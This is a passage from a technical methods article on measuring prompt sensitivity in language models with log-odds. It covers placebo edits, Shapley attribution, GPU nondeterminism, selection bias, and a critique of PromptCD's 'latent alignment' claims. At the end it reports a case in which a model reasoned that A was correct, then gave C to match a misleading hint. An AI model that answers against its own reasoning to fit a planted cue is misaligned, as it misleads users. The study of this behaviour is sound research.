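Adding four zero-width spaces, which are invisible characters that mark where a line may break, raised Muse Glimmer's probability of "A" from 0.438 to 0.531 and changed which answer was more likely. Adding a fifth lowered the probability to exactly 0.500. Mohammadi also wrote sixteen versions of the flight question with different prices and travel times, and extra line breaks changed the log-odds on all sixteen for Muse Glimmer and both Gemma models.

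Asking the same question many times would not reveal this problem. If someone samples 1,000 replies from Gemma 4 12B under the original wording, about 915 will choose Flight A, which gives a standard 95% interval of roughly 90% to 93%. That interval applies only to the exact text of the prompt. It doesn't include 59%, the share choosing Flight A after five blank lines are added, and sampling a million replies would only make it narrower.

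### Comparing wording with a price change

A shift of 0.5 nats is hard to judge without a comparison. Mohammadi therefore combined ten harmless edits to the flight question with one change that should matter, raising the price of Flight A from $200 to $350. The edits included replacing "costs" with "is priced at", replacing "Flight" with "Option", and adding a blank line. Each of the eleven changes could be present or absent, which gave 2,048 versions of the question.

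His published values for Muse Glimmer give these log-odds of "A" over "B":

| | Original wording | All ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Flight A costs $200 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Flight A costs $350 | −3.50 | −2.25 |

At the original price, the ten edits together made "A" the more likely answer. They also reduced the effect of raising the price, which lowered the log-odds by 3.25 nats in the original wording but by only 2.50 nats in the edited wording.

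Since the effect of each change depends on the other, there is no obvious way to divide the total shift of −2.00 nats between them. Mohammadi used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a change's effect over every possible order of the changes. If we treat the ten edits as a single change, there are only two orders. The price contributes −3.25 when it comes first and −2.50 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is −2.875. The edits contribute 0.50 when they come first and 1.25 when they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.875. The two values add up to the total shift of −2.00.

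Mohammadi applied the same rule to all eleven changes separately. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the sizes of the ten edits' values added up to more than the size of the price's value on half of the sixteen flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price outweighed the edits on three quarters of the questions. This compares one price change with the sum of ten edits, so it doesn't mean that a typical rewording matters as much as $150. For Muse Glimmer, the median size of the price's value was 1.51 nats, and the highest median for any single edit was 0.33.

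An average can also hide effects that cancel. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 0.38 nats when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 nats when it was the last of the ten edits. The edit's Shapley value was −0.08, which could easily be mistaken for no effect.

Differences in wording can change a study's conclusions. Mohammadi calculated the dollar value of an hour of travel time implied by Muse Glimmer's choices in questions about flights. This value ranged from about $47 to $86 across 1,024 wordings of the questions.

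In a further analysis, he replaced every word of the question with an underscore and restored the words in random orders. The two prices and two travel times received only 11.2% of the total credit for Muse Glimmer's answer, and the word with the largest share was the "B" at the end of the instruction. But the model still used the prices. On the ten questions where one flight was better in some respect and worse in none, all four models chose it by at least 2.38 nats. The percentage also depends heavily on how one groups the words. For Qwen, the median share of the prices and times was 19.1% when every word counted separately and 64.7% when all the other words counted as one unit.

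### A cue that worked in one wording

Mohammadi also tested a familiar sales technique, writing "costs only $200" instead of "costs $200". In the original wording of the flight question, "only" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Four invisible characters had produced exactly the same increase, so this result alone doesn't show that the model responds to framing as people do.

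He then added "only" to all 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce. It lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in 429 wordings, raised it in 347 and left it unchanged in 248. The average effect was −0.01 nats. (Muse Glimmer's log-odds mostly fall on multiples of 1/16 nat, so some of the 248 unchanged cases may be small effects that disappeared in rounding.)

Other cues had effects that clearly don't depend on one phrasing, though they ran opposite to the expected direction. Writing "as much as $350" should make the expensive flight less attractive, but it lowered Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper one in all 1,024 wordings, by an average of 0.89 nats. With Gemma 4 31B, "only" lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in 1,021 wordings, by an average of about 3 nats.

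Shifts may still depend on the question. The word "only" had a large effect on Gemma 4 31B in just two of the eight flight questions with unequal prices, the two where the cheaper flight was slower. On the other six, the average effect was at most 0.07 nats. An experimenter therefore has to vary both the wording and the questions.

### Using placebo edits

The same approach works for conflicting facts. Placebo edits are changes to the prompt that should not affect the answer, and their effects show how far the log-odds move anyway. The procedure has five steps:

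1. Write the placebo edits before running the model, and record which changes should move the answer and which should not.
2. For each question, measure the log-odds with the original prompt.
3. Apply the placebo edits one at a time and record each shift from the original.
4. Make the intended change, such as adding the false fact, and record its shift.
5. Compare the intended shift with the placebo shifts for the same question.

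Writing the edits in advance matters because someone who has seen the results can keep the wording that gives the hoped-for answer, perhaps without realizing it. Mohammadi calls this prompt hacking. Deciding which edits are harmless also takes care. He left out the change from "do you prefer" to "would you choose", because a person might prefer one flight and still choose the other.

Suppose the question is about the official language of France, and ten placebo edits shift the log-odds of "English" over "French" by −0.9, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.1 nats. The experimenter has decided beforehand that an intended shift must be larger in absolute value than every placebo shift. A shift of 0.7 nats fails because two of the placebo edits moved the log-odds further. A shift of 6.5 nats passes, since it is almost six times the largest placebo shift.

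These are about the sizes of the shifts for "Arabic" and "English" in the *PromptCD* table. But the placebo values here are invented, and the table includes no placebo edits, so we can't say whether the "Arabic" shift was larger than harmless rewording would have caused.

One can also express the comparison as a proportion. If $b$ of $K$ placebo shifts are at least as large as the intended one, the proportion is

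$$\frac{b+1}{K+1}$$

This gives 3/11, or 27%, for the 0.7-nat shift and 1/11, or 9%, for the 6.5-nat shift. With ten placebo edits, the result can't be lower than 9%, and reaching 5% takes at least nineteen. The calculation assumes that the intended change, if its meaning had no effect, would behave like another placebo edit. A blank line is a poor comparison for an added sentence, so some placebo edits should add a sentence of similar length on an unrelated subject.

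Mohammadi's published values allow the same test on a real model. When he applied the ten edits to Muse Glimmer's flight question one at a time, the largest shift in the log-odds was 0.50 nats. The price change shifted them by 3.25 nats, more than any of the ten edits, so it passes. The word "only" shifted them by 0.38 nats, and three of the ten edits shifted them at least as much, so it fails.

He also tested personas, which tell the model whom to imitate. The persona "You are a consumer." lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, a drop of 2.1 nats in log-odds and barely more than the effect of five blank lines. A persona describing a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices raised the log-odds by about 13 nats, far more than the 3.5-nat range that line breaks produced.

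A shift that fails the test may still be real. Suppose that adding a fact raises the log-odds by 0.6 to 0.8 nats in each of twenty wordings. The log-odds might differ by several nats between wordings, but comparing each wording with and without the fact cancels most of that difference. The experimenter can conclude that the fact has a consistent effect, although a careless rewording could have a larger one.

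### Averaging over questions and wordings

Most experiments ask about the average shift over many questions. The analysis should subtract the two conditions within each question before averaging, because questions start from very different log-odds. Three invented questions show how much this helps:

| | Log-odds without the fact | With the fact | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
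| Question 2 | 8.0 | 7.1 | −0.9 |
| Question 3 | 14.0 | 13.3 | −0.7 |

The average shift is −0.8 nats, with a standard error of 0.06. Treating the two columns as separate groups of questions would give the same average difference, but the variation between questions would raise the standard error to 4.9, too large to detect the shift.

Wording needs the same treatment. For question $q$ in wording $k$, the shift is

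$$D_{qk} = L_{qk}^{\text{fact}} - L_{qk}^{\text{no fact}}$$

With 100 questions and ten wordings there are 1,000 such shifts, but they are not 1,000 independent measurements, since those from the same question or the same wording tend to resemble each other. If every question uses the same set of wordings, the standard error of the average is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{QK}}$$

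where $Q$ and $K$ are the numbers of questions and wordings, $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard deviations of the shift between questions and between wordings, and $\sigma_r$ is that of the remaining variation. With invented values of 2 nats for $\sigma_q$ and 0.5 for each of the others, the standard errors are:

| Questions | Wordings | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 |
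| 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.17 |

Asking ten times as many questions in a single wording barely reduces the error, while using ten wordings halves it. An experiment with one wording also can't measure $\sigma_w$, so its reported error would leave out the error due to wording. With 1,000 questions, the reported error would be about 0.07 nats instead of 0.50.

Some evidence suggests that wording can cause more variation than the question itself. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) combined twelve prompt templates with 500 items from each of several datasets, using models from 2024 or earlier, and found that the template typically affected the logits more than the question did. Raw logits can include changes shared by the whole vocabulary, though, so this may overstate the effect on a choice between two answers.

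Resampling gives an interval without the formula. A program randomly draws questions from the original set, with replacement, until it has as many as the set contains. It draws wordings in the same way, computes the average shift for that combination, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the averages. If each question has its own rewordings instead of shared templates, the program should draw them separately within each question. It should draw questions about the same fact as a group. With only three or four wordings, the interval will be rough because so few can't reliably represent the others that someone might have written.

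A published interval may cover only one source of uncertainty. Mohammadi computed his intervals by resampling the random orders in which he restored the words of a prompt, so they show how precisely he estimated each Shapley value for a given question. He notes that they do not extend to other questions.

### Numerical differences between identical runs

Repeating an unchanged prompt can reveal small differences in the arithmetic, but not the effects of wording. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

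The order of the additions can change even when the prompt stays the same. Servers usually process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect how a graphics processor (GPU) divides up its sums. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a Thinking Machines Lab post that identifies changes in batch size, caused by varying traffic, as the main reason the same request gives different results. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the individual GPU programs can be perfectly repeatable for inputs of the same shape.

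Running each prompt alone removes this source of variation. *BlockLock* (2026) found that repeated runs with a batch size of 1 agreed exactly on the twenty highest logits. With ordinary batching, agreement varied between datasets and was still complete in some cases. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) got bit-for-bit identical results by keeping the same hardware model, software, number format and division of work between processors. Changing the number of requests in the batch could alter the results, but changing the text of those requests never did. Major updates to the software libraries changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

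Mohammadi ran three of his models with a setting that prevents other prompts in the batch from affecting the result, and his checks found no difference. The setting was unavailable for Qwen 3.8 27B, whose log-odds moved by up to 0.25 nats when the batch changed. The largest discrepancy in any of his checks on that model was 0.31 nats, so in the framing experiment he counted Qwen's shifts as zero unless they exceeded this amount.

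According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the programs that Thinking Machines Lab released make results repeatable on one device but slow matrix multiplication by about 20%, and the results still depend on the type of GPU. An experimenter who runs two prompting conditions on different types of GPU could therefore mistake a hardware difference for an effect of the prompt. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the number of GPUs and the arithmetic precision can also change answers under greedy decoding.

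Higher precision reduces the problem. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit calculations with 32-bit ones and traced most of the error to rounding between steps. The GPU programs usually calculate with 32 bits internally but round the result to 16 bits before passing it on, and these errors grow from layer to layer. On medical exam questions, answers rarely changed until the accumulated error passed a threshold, then changed much more often. Using 32 bits throughout made text generation 4.2 to 13.1 times slower. That is a serious drawback for a public service, but it may be acceptable in an experiment that reads a single token per prompt.

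The size of the variation also depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or log-odds. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models on several types of GPU, with batch sizes from 2 to 16, and recorded how the probabilities varied between runs. They compared tokens only up to the point where the replies diverged, so that the preceding text was identical. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. A constant amount of noise in the log-odds would produce much of this pattern, because the same change in log-odds has little effect on a probability near 0 or 1. The log-odds of a very unlikely answer may therefore be just as noisy as those of a near tie.

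A simple check is to run the original prompt alone and in batches of several sizes, and to treat any shift within the resulting range as zero. In Mohammadi's study, the numerical differences were much smaller than the largest formatting effects, so a shift outside this range could still have reflected sensitivity to wording.

### The error of keeping only unchanged answers

Someone interested in hidden shifts may be tempted to discard every question whose answer changed and average the rest. This gives the wrong average, because the size of the shift helps determine which questions remain. Suppose that the original answer leads by 2 nats on each of four questions, and a new prompt moves the log-odds toward the rival answer by different amounts:

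| Question | Lead before | Shift toward the rival | Lead after | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | same |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | same |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | changed |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 | changed |

The average shift across all questions is 2.0 nats. Averaging only the two questions whose answers stayed the same gives 1.0, because any shift above 2 nats changes the answer and so excludes the question. Averaging only the questions whose answers changed gives 3.0.

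The same mistake can make a stronger prompt look weaker. If another prompt produced shifts of 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 nats, the average shift would be 2.75 nats. But only the first answer would stay the same, so the average for unchanged answers would be 0.5 nats.

Keeping only the questions whose final answer stays the same can create an apparent average shift when there is none. Suppose the original answer leads by 0.5 nats on each of two questions, and a harmless edit moves the first by 1 nat toward the rival answer and the second by 1 nat away from it. The average shift is zero. But the model's answer to the first question changes, so that question is excluded, and the remaining one shows a shift of 1 nat in favor of the original answer.

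Published averages that cover only unchanged answers can understate how far preferences move overall, because larger movements are more likely to change the answer. For example, the figures for unchanged answers in *MM-SystemOneBias* are correct for those cases but probably lower than the average movement across all cases.

The main analysis should therefore include every question, whether or not its answer changed. An experimenter who wants to study questions with a secure original answer can select them by their lead before the change, preferably measured in a separate wording. To show how common hidden shifts are, the experimenter can count the questions where the answer stayed the same but the log-odds moved further than under any placebo edit, then divide by the total number of questions tested. In the four-question example, if no placebo edit moved the log-odds by more than 1 nat, only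 question 2 would count, giving one in four.

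## Testing whether the token shift says anything about behaviour

A shift larger than every placebo shift is a real change in the model's output probabilities. In *PromptCD*, Bi and colleagues go further, concluding from such shifts that the model already tends to follow the supplied text and lacks only the "decisiveness" to do so. They use the term "latent alignment" for cases where an instruction to follow the text raises the probability of the contextual answer, but greedy decoding still produces the parametric one. They call the facts that resist the instruction "stubborn knowledge" and suggest two causes, too much confidence in the old answer or too little in the new one.

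The numbers can be explained more simply, without assuming that something is holding a tendency back. The probability of "English" rose but stayed below that of "French", going from 7.055 nats behind to 0.516 nats behind, and greedy decoding picks the most probable token. The gap also can't be used to distinguish between the two suggested causes of stubbornness, since it is the same whether one calls "French" too strong or "English" too weak.

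If the shift reflects a tendency to follow the text, it should help predict what the model writes in complete replies, under stronger instructions and on related questions. The simpler interpretation is that it predicts only how often each token appears at that position, in which case any further claim needs separate evidence.

### PromptCD's decoding method

Bi and colleagues designed a decoding method, which they also call PromptCD, to amplify the supposed tendency, and they treat its success as confirmation that the tendency exists. At each step, the method subtracts part of the log-probabilities under the negative prompt (rely on memory) from those under the positive prompt (follow the text). Writing $L_+$ and $L_-$ for the log-odds of the contextual answer over the parametric one under the two prompts, the adjusted log-odds are

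$$L_{\text{adj}} = L_+ - \gamma L_-$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the subtraction. Bi and colleagues used 0.5. With that value, a contextual answer that is behind under both prompts moves ahead whenever the positive prompt leaves it less than half as far behind as the negative prompt does. The change of answer is therefore another way of expressing the difference between the two prompts. It doesn't add independent evidence of a tendency.

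The case table in *PromptCD* doesn't give scores under negative prompts, but its scores from before the prompt change can stand in for them to illustrate the arithmetic:

| Contextual answer | Log-odds under the stand-in negative prompt | Log-odds under the positive prompt | Adjusted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −7.055 | −0.516 | 3.01 |
| Arabic | −2.003 | −1.294 | −0.29 |
| Australia | −13.657 | −4.636 | 2.19 |

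"Australia" moves ahead of "Europe", although it had only about one hundredth of the probability of "Europe" under the positive prompt. "Arabic" stays behind "Spanish" despite having more than a quarter of its probability. The subtraction favours tokens that were unlikely under the negative prompt, so it doesn't simply select the answers that were closest in probability to the top one.

A second rule limits this effect by removing every token whose probability under the positive prompt is below a set fraction of the top token's. A fraction of 10%, for example, would remove "Australia". When Bi and colleagues switched the rule off, the share of replies that contained either answer fell from 77.8% to 30.7% for Llama 2 7B and from 89.8% to 62.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. The subtraction by itself often promotes text that belongs to neither answer, so when it promotes a token, that is weak evidence that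 the model tended toward it.

The method does change what models write. On questions from Natural Questions with altered passages, Bi and colleagues measured how often the reply contained the contextual answer. They compared their method with a plain prompt, an attributed prompt, which asks for the answer according to the text, and an opinion-based prompt, which presents the text as someone's statement and asks what that person thinks:

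| Model (all from 2023 or 2024) | Plain prompt | Attributed prompt | Opinion-based prompt | PromptCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4% | 64.4% | 74.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.9% | 74.4% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.2% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.4% | 82.4% | 82.6% | 90.4% |

With ordinary decoding, the opinion-based prompt achieved 96% of PromptCD's gain over the plain prompt for Llama 2, 68% for Mistral and 54% for Qwen. For Llama 3, the attributed prompt scored higher than PromptCD.

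That last comparison makes the prompt look better than it was, because it counts replies that also contained the parametric answer. With the attributed prompt, 74.4% of Llama 3's replies contained the contextual answer and 41.4% contained the parametric answer. These add up to 115.8%, so at least 15.8% of replies contained both and at most 58.6% contained only the contextual answer. PromptCD was better at keeping the parametric answer out of the reply. It appeared in just 6.6% of replies, so at least 66.1% contained only the contextual answer.

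The table has no column for PromptCD's own positive prompt with ordinary decoding, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the subtraction and how much from the prompt's wording.

### Probability gaps and editing accuracy

*Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* gives more direct evidence that token probabilities track behaviour. Bi and colleagues measured the average difference in probability between the contextual and parametric tokens for two Llama 2 models, with and without the factuality methods they were testing. They report that this difference "correlates well" with editing accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's answer used the false facts in the prompt.

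They give no correlation coefficient, and each model contributes only five data points. For the 7B model with three worked examples in the prompt, three of the methods had nearly equal accuracies (52.3%, 51.9% and 50.1%), so the pattern depends heavily on the two extremes, 68.5% without any method and 26.7% with TruthX.

Some agreement between the token shift and accuracy is also unavoidable, because when an answer is one or two tokens long, the scores at the divergence token largely decide which answer the model writes. A method that lowers the contextual token's probability on many questions will therefore usually lower accuracy too. The correlation is a useful check that the capturing algorithm found relevant tokens. But because it compares methods, it doesn't show that a shift on a question whose answer stayed the same predicts anything else about that question.

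In *PromptCD*, Bi and colleagues report that knowledge becomes more stubborn as models get larger. But in the earlier paper's experiments, with three worked examples, the 13B version of Llama 2 gave the answer that followed from the false facts 78.3% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the 7B version. Whether a fact counts as stubborn may depend on how the prompt presents the new fact.

### When first-token scores and written answers disagree

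Multiple-choice tests give a reason to doubt that token scores describe complete replies. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities of the letters "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply and treat the most probable letter as the model's choice. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared this choice with the option the model selected in its written reply. They tested six chat models with greedy decoding and presented each question ten times with the options in different orders. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to Google's Gemma 7B.

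Both studies used the MMLU exam and told the models to give only a single letter. The Gemma figures below come from *Look at the Text* and the others from *My Answer is C*:

| Model | Choices that disagreed | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy of written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
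| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The first-token choice and the written answer often disagreed because the reply began with something other than the answer letter. Llama 2 started its replies with a space token, and Gemma usually wrote "Answer:" before the letter. At the first position, the four letters might share a tiny part of the probability, and the most probable of them could differ from the letter the model wrote later. *Look at the Text* also tested the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. These choices were slightly more stable when the questions were edited, but the written answers were still more stable.

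Refusals caused further disagreement, because ranking four letters always produces a top answer, even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal. Llama 2 7B refused to answer about half of 414 survey questions about public issues, and the mismatch on that set reached 66.2%. The prompt could also affect the two measures differently. After an example that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave "C" for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

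Written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the options moved. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the answers across different option orders, which is 0 bits when the answer never changes and 1 bit when two answers are equally common. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 bits for first-token answers and 0.68 bits for written answers. For Mistral 7B v0.2, which usually did start its answer with the option letter, both were 0.52 bits.

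These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their mismatch rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. Mohammadi's 2026 measurements suggest the problem is smaller when a question asks for a single letter, since the pair mass was usually high. But the pair mass was very low for one model on at least one question, and a model that begins with the expected letter can still contradict it later in the reply. Each new model therefore needs its own comparison of token scores with written answers.

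A fixed prefix doesn't remove that need, because it also stops the model from starting with a refusal or a remark that the passage is wrong.

### Sampling complete answers

The simplest test of behaviour is to sample many complete replies under each prompting condition and count the answers. At temperature $T$, if B is behind A by $L$ nats, the expected share of B among replies that give either token is

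$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{L/T}}$$

For two of the answers in the *PromptCD* table, this gives:

| Temperature | "English", 0.516 nats behind | "Australia", 4.636 nats behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.009% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.96% |
| 2 | 44% | 9.0% |

If the experimenter supplies a fixed prefix and samples only the next token, the results must match this table apart from chance, because the sampler draws from the same probabilities that produced the prediction. A mismatch would point to an error in the program. To learn something new, the experimenter has to let the model write the whole reply, including the opening.

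The experimenter then classifies each reply, for example as the contextual answer, the parametric answer, both, neither or a refusal. They can group the questions by predicted contextual share and compare each group's prediction with its replies. If the measurement describes behaviour well, replies that give one of the two answers should give the contextual one about 30% to 40% of the time when the predicted share is in that range. Likewise, if the predicted share rises from 5% to 35% between two prompts, the observed share should rise by about 30 percentage points.

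Searching for the answer's words can be a very unreliable way to sort the replies. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues found that string matching correctly identified the model's choice in only 55% of replies to survey questions. A 7B model that they trained on 80 labelled replies was correct 96% of the time, which rose to 99% with 1,000 labelled replies. For two short answers, a person could sort a few hundred replies by hand and test an automatic method against them.

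Rare answers take many samples to measure. If the predicted share is 0.96%, two hundred replies would contain "Australia" about twice on average, with a 15% chance that it doesn't appear at all. Raising the temperature makes the answer more common, but it also makes every later token less predictable, so the replies may become incoherent for reasons unrelated to the shift. Results are easier to interpret at temperatures between about 0.5 and 1, and log-odds can be used for answers too rare to count.

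### Forcing a token and letting the model continue

An experimenter can study a rare answer without waiting for the model to produce it. They supply the fixed prefix and one divergence token, such as "English", let the model write the rest, and then repeat the process with "French". This shows whether the divergence token determines which answer the reply gives.

A model may write the contextual answer and then reject it. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi and colleagues print a reply that begins "The official language is German, based on the provided context", then describes this as incorrect and gives English instead. The probability of "German" at the divergence token would count toward the contextual answer, although the final answer, English, is the parametric one.

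The forced continuations make it possible to correct for this. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the two divergence tokens, and let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the shares of forced continuations that end with B as the final answer. If the pair mass is close to 1, the probability of B as the final answer is approximately

$$p_A q_A + p_B q_B$$

Suppose a new instruction raises the probability of "English" from 2% to 30%. If the model always keeps its first choice, the share of replies that end up answering "English" rises by 28 percentage points. If it keeps "English" only 20% of the time and never switches to it from "French", the share rises from 0.4% to 6%. The token shift is the same in both cases, but its effect on the final answer is one fifth as large in the second. The experimenter should measure $q_A$ and $q_B$ separately under each prompt, because an instruction to follow the text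 might also make retractions less common.

Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, show how little a token's probability may reveal when the token doesn't commit the reply to an answer. They wanted to get more varied attempts from models in training. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, they ranked the possible first tokens of the reply, forced a chosen one and let the model continue as usual:

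| Model | Average probability, 1st-ranked token | Average probability, 20th-ranked token | Correct after 1st | Correct after 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 65.3% | 0.0013% | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B (2026) | 97.4% | 0.00038% | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 99.5% | 0.00003% | 96.7% | 96.6% |

For Gemma 4, the average probabilities correspond to a gap of about 15 nats, but accuracy barely changed. Qwen3.6's accuracy fell by 6.3 points, which is substantial but small compared with odds of roughly 260,000 to 1.

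These first tokens are mostly openers such as "First", "Let" and "To", and a model can reach the same solution after any of them. On one problem, replies that began with "Convert" and "Initially", the 19th and 20th most likely openings, reached the same correct answer as replies with the top two. "French" and "English" are different because each names an answer. The result is a reason not to infer preferences from a token just because it comes first, but it doesn't show that forcing an answer token would have as little effect. The first token mattered more in the version of Gemma 4 31B without chat training, where accuracy fell from 70.0% after the most likely token to 55.3% after the 20th.

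A second experiment used tokens at a real point of disagreement, although the disagreement was between two models. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, compared Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 base model, with versions that had received further training. Both models worked on the same GSM8K problem with greedy decoding until they first disagreed on a token that carried content. Zhou then forced either the trained model's token or the base model's token, let the trained model finish the reply, and scored only the text after the forced token:

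| Trained version | Problems | Correct after its own token | Correct after the base model's token | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instruct | 1,120 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 3.2 points (0.5 to 5.8) |
| Tulu Final | 1,243 | 80.9% | 78.4% | 2.5 points (0.5 to 4.5) |

A single token therefore affected later correctness, but the net effect was small, at 36 problems for the Instruct model. The width of the interval for these paired results implies that roughly 230 of the 1,120 answers differed in correctness between the two continuations, but the gains and losses largely cancelled.

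Some of those changes might have followed any rewording at that point. An experiment on competing answers could check this by also forcing a harmless alternative, such as a synonym, as a control. Zhou's experiment also tested whether the choice of token mattered, but it did not compare the size of the log-odds with the size of the effect. Validating the log-odds requires making that comparison across questions.

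### Strengthening the prompt

If an answer is only just ahead, a slightly stronger instruction should change it. The experimenter can write several instructions of increasing strength, measure each question's log-odds under the weakest one, and see which answers change as the instructions get stronger. If the log-odds shifted by the same amount for every question, the answers would change in order of their leads, smallest first. In practice the shifts vary, so the test is whether answers with small leads usually change before those with large ones.

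Worked examples are another way to strengthen a prompt. In the factuality experiments by Bi and colleagues, Llama 2 7B's editing accuracy rose from 68.5% with three examples to 78.7% with five and 81.3% with ten. At least 10.2% of the questions must have gone from wrong to right between three and five examples. Comparing their leads at three examples with those of questions that stayed wrong would test whether the lead predicts which answers change. The comparison needs the lead for each question, because accuracy doesn't show which questions were close.

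A refinement of the test distinguishes "latent alignment" from the plainer reading more sharply. In this invented example, two questions have the same remaining lead but reached it by different routes:

| | Lead of parametric answer, neutral instruction | Lead, mild instruction | Shift toward contextual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 8.0 nats | 1.0 nat | 7.0 nats |
| Question 2 | 1.2 nats | 1.0 nat | 0.2 nats |

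If the shift reflects a tendency to follow the text, and further encouragement strengthens that tendency, the answer to question 1 should change before the answer to question 2. If only the remaining lead matters, both should be about equally likely to change. With many questions, the experimenter can pair those with similar leads and check whether the answer with the larger earlier shift tends to change first. If it doesn't, calling the shift "latent alignment" adds no predictive power beyond the lead.

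A positive result would show that instructions consistently have more effect on some questions than on others, but not why. The experimenter would still need the mention-only control, and should measure the leads and shifts in a different wording from the one used to test the stronger instructions.

### What would justify calling a shift "internal" or "hidden"

The shift can accurately be called "hidden" if that means only that the greedy answer doesn't reveal it, which output probabilities can show. Calling it a hidden belief, or an internal decision to follow the text, is a claim about how the model produced those probabilities. That claim needs causal evidence, which the experimenter can get by changing a value inside the model and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

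Zhou gives an example of why the output isn't enough. He trained copies of Qwen3-4B (2025) and Llama 3.1 8B to give the same answers in four formats, such as plain text or reversed text. One copy of each model learned to respond to ordinary instructions, and another to made-up codes such as "::DAX::". Both copies of each model used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

Zhou looked for internal differences by combining the earlier layers of one model with the later layers of another. For each trained copy, he measured how much its later layers raised the target token's lead when they received values from its own earlier layers, and again when they received values from the original model's earlier layers. The difference between the two increases shows how much the later layers depend on the changes training made to the earlier layers. On average, this dependence was 5.56 logits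 greater for the copy trained on codes in Qwen and 4.18 greater in Llama. The copies had learned the same responses, but their later layers depended to different degrees on the changes in their earlier layers, which their answers alone would not have revealed. Zhou cautions that the measure doesn't identify the specific mechanism, and that such combined models don't occur in normal use.

Looking at internal values without changing them provides weaker evidence. In their factuality study, Bi and colleagues reduced 4,096 internal values for each captured token to a point on a two-dimensional map. After they added new facts to the prompt, the points for ordinary Llama 2 7B moved far from their earlier positions, while those for TruthX stayed close. This fits their finding that TruthX made the model less responsive to the text. But t-SNE, the mapping method they used, can distort distances. The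 internal values could also differ simply because the prompts contained different words, and the map doesn't show which differences caused the answer.

For the French example, an experimenter could run the model on two prompts of equal length, one with the false statement and one with "The official language of Belize is English". The experimenter could then copy internal values from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, to see which values raise the log-odds of "English" over "French". Huang and Liu used the same kind of replacement to show that stored results carried the change from 17 to 15. If those values cause the shift, copying their counterparts from the second run into the first should lower the log-odds.

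Even this would show only where the shift arises, so the experimenter should try the same replacement with other questions. If the values represent the claim that France's official language is English, inserting them should also change the model's answer about which language French courts use, but not its answer about Spain's official language. If "English" becomes more probable after both questions, the values probably promote the word itself, and "latent alignment" would be the wrong term.

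## Models that reason first and models with limited probability access

The measurements so far use a probability at one position in a short reply. Many current models first write a long passage of reasoning, which usually determines the answer before the model starts to write it. Some providers also return only a few token probabilities, or none.

### When the reasoning already states the answer

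*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) gives an example from the open-weight model Step-3.5-Flash. The prompt contained an anatomy question and a misleading hint that the answer was C. The model worked out in its reasoning that A was correct, then wrote "But the answer key says C" and decided to go with C. Its visible answer was the single letter "C". That letter almost certainly had a probability near 1, because the model had already weighed A against C and stated its choice in the reasoning.

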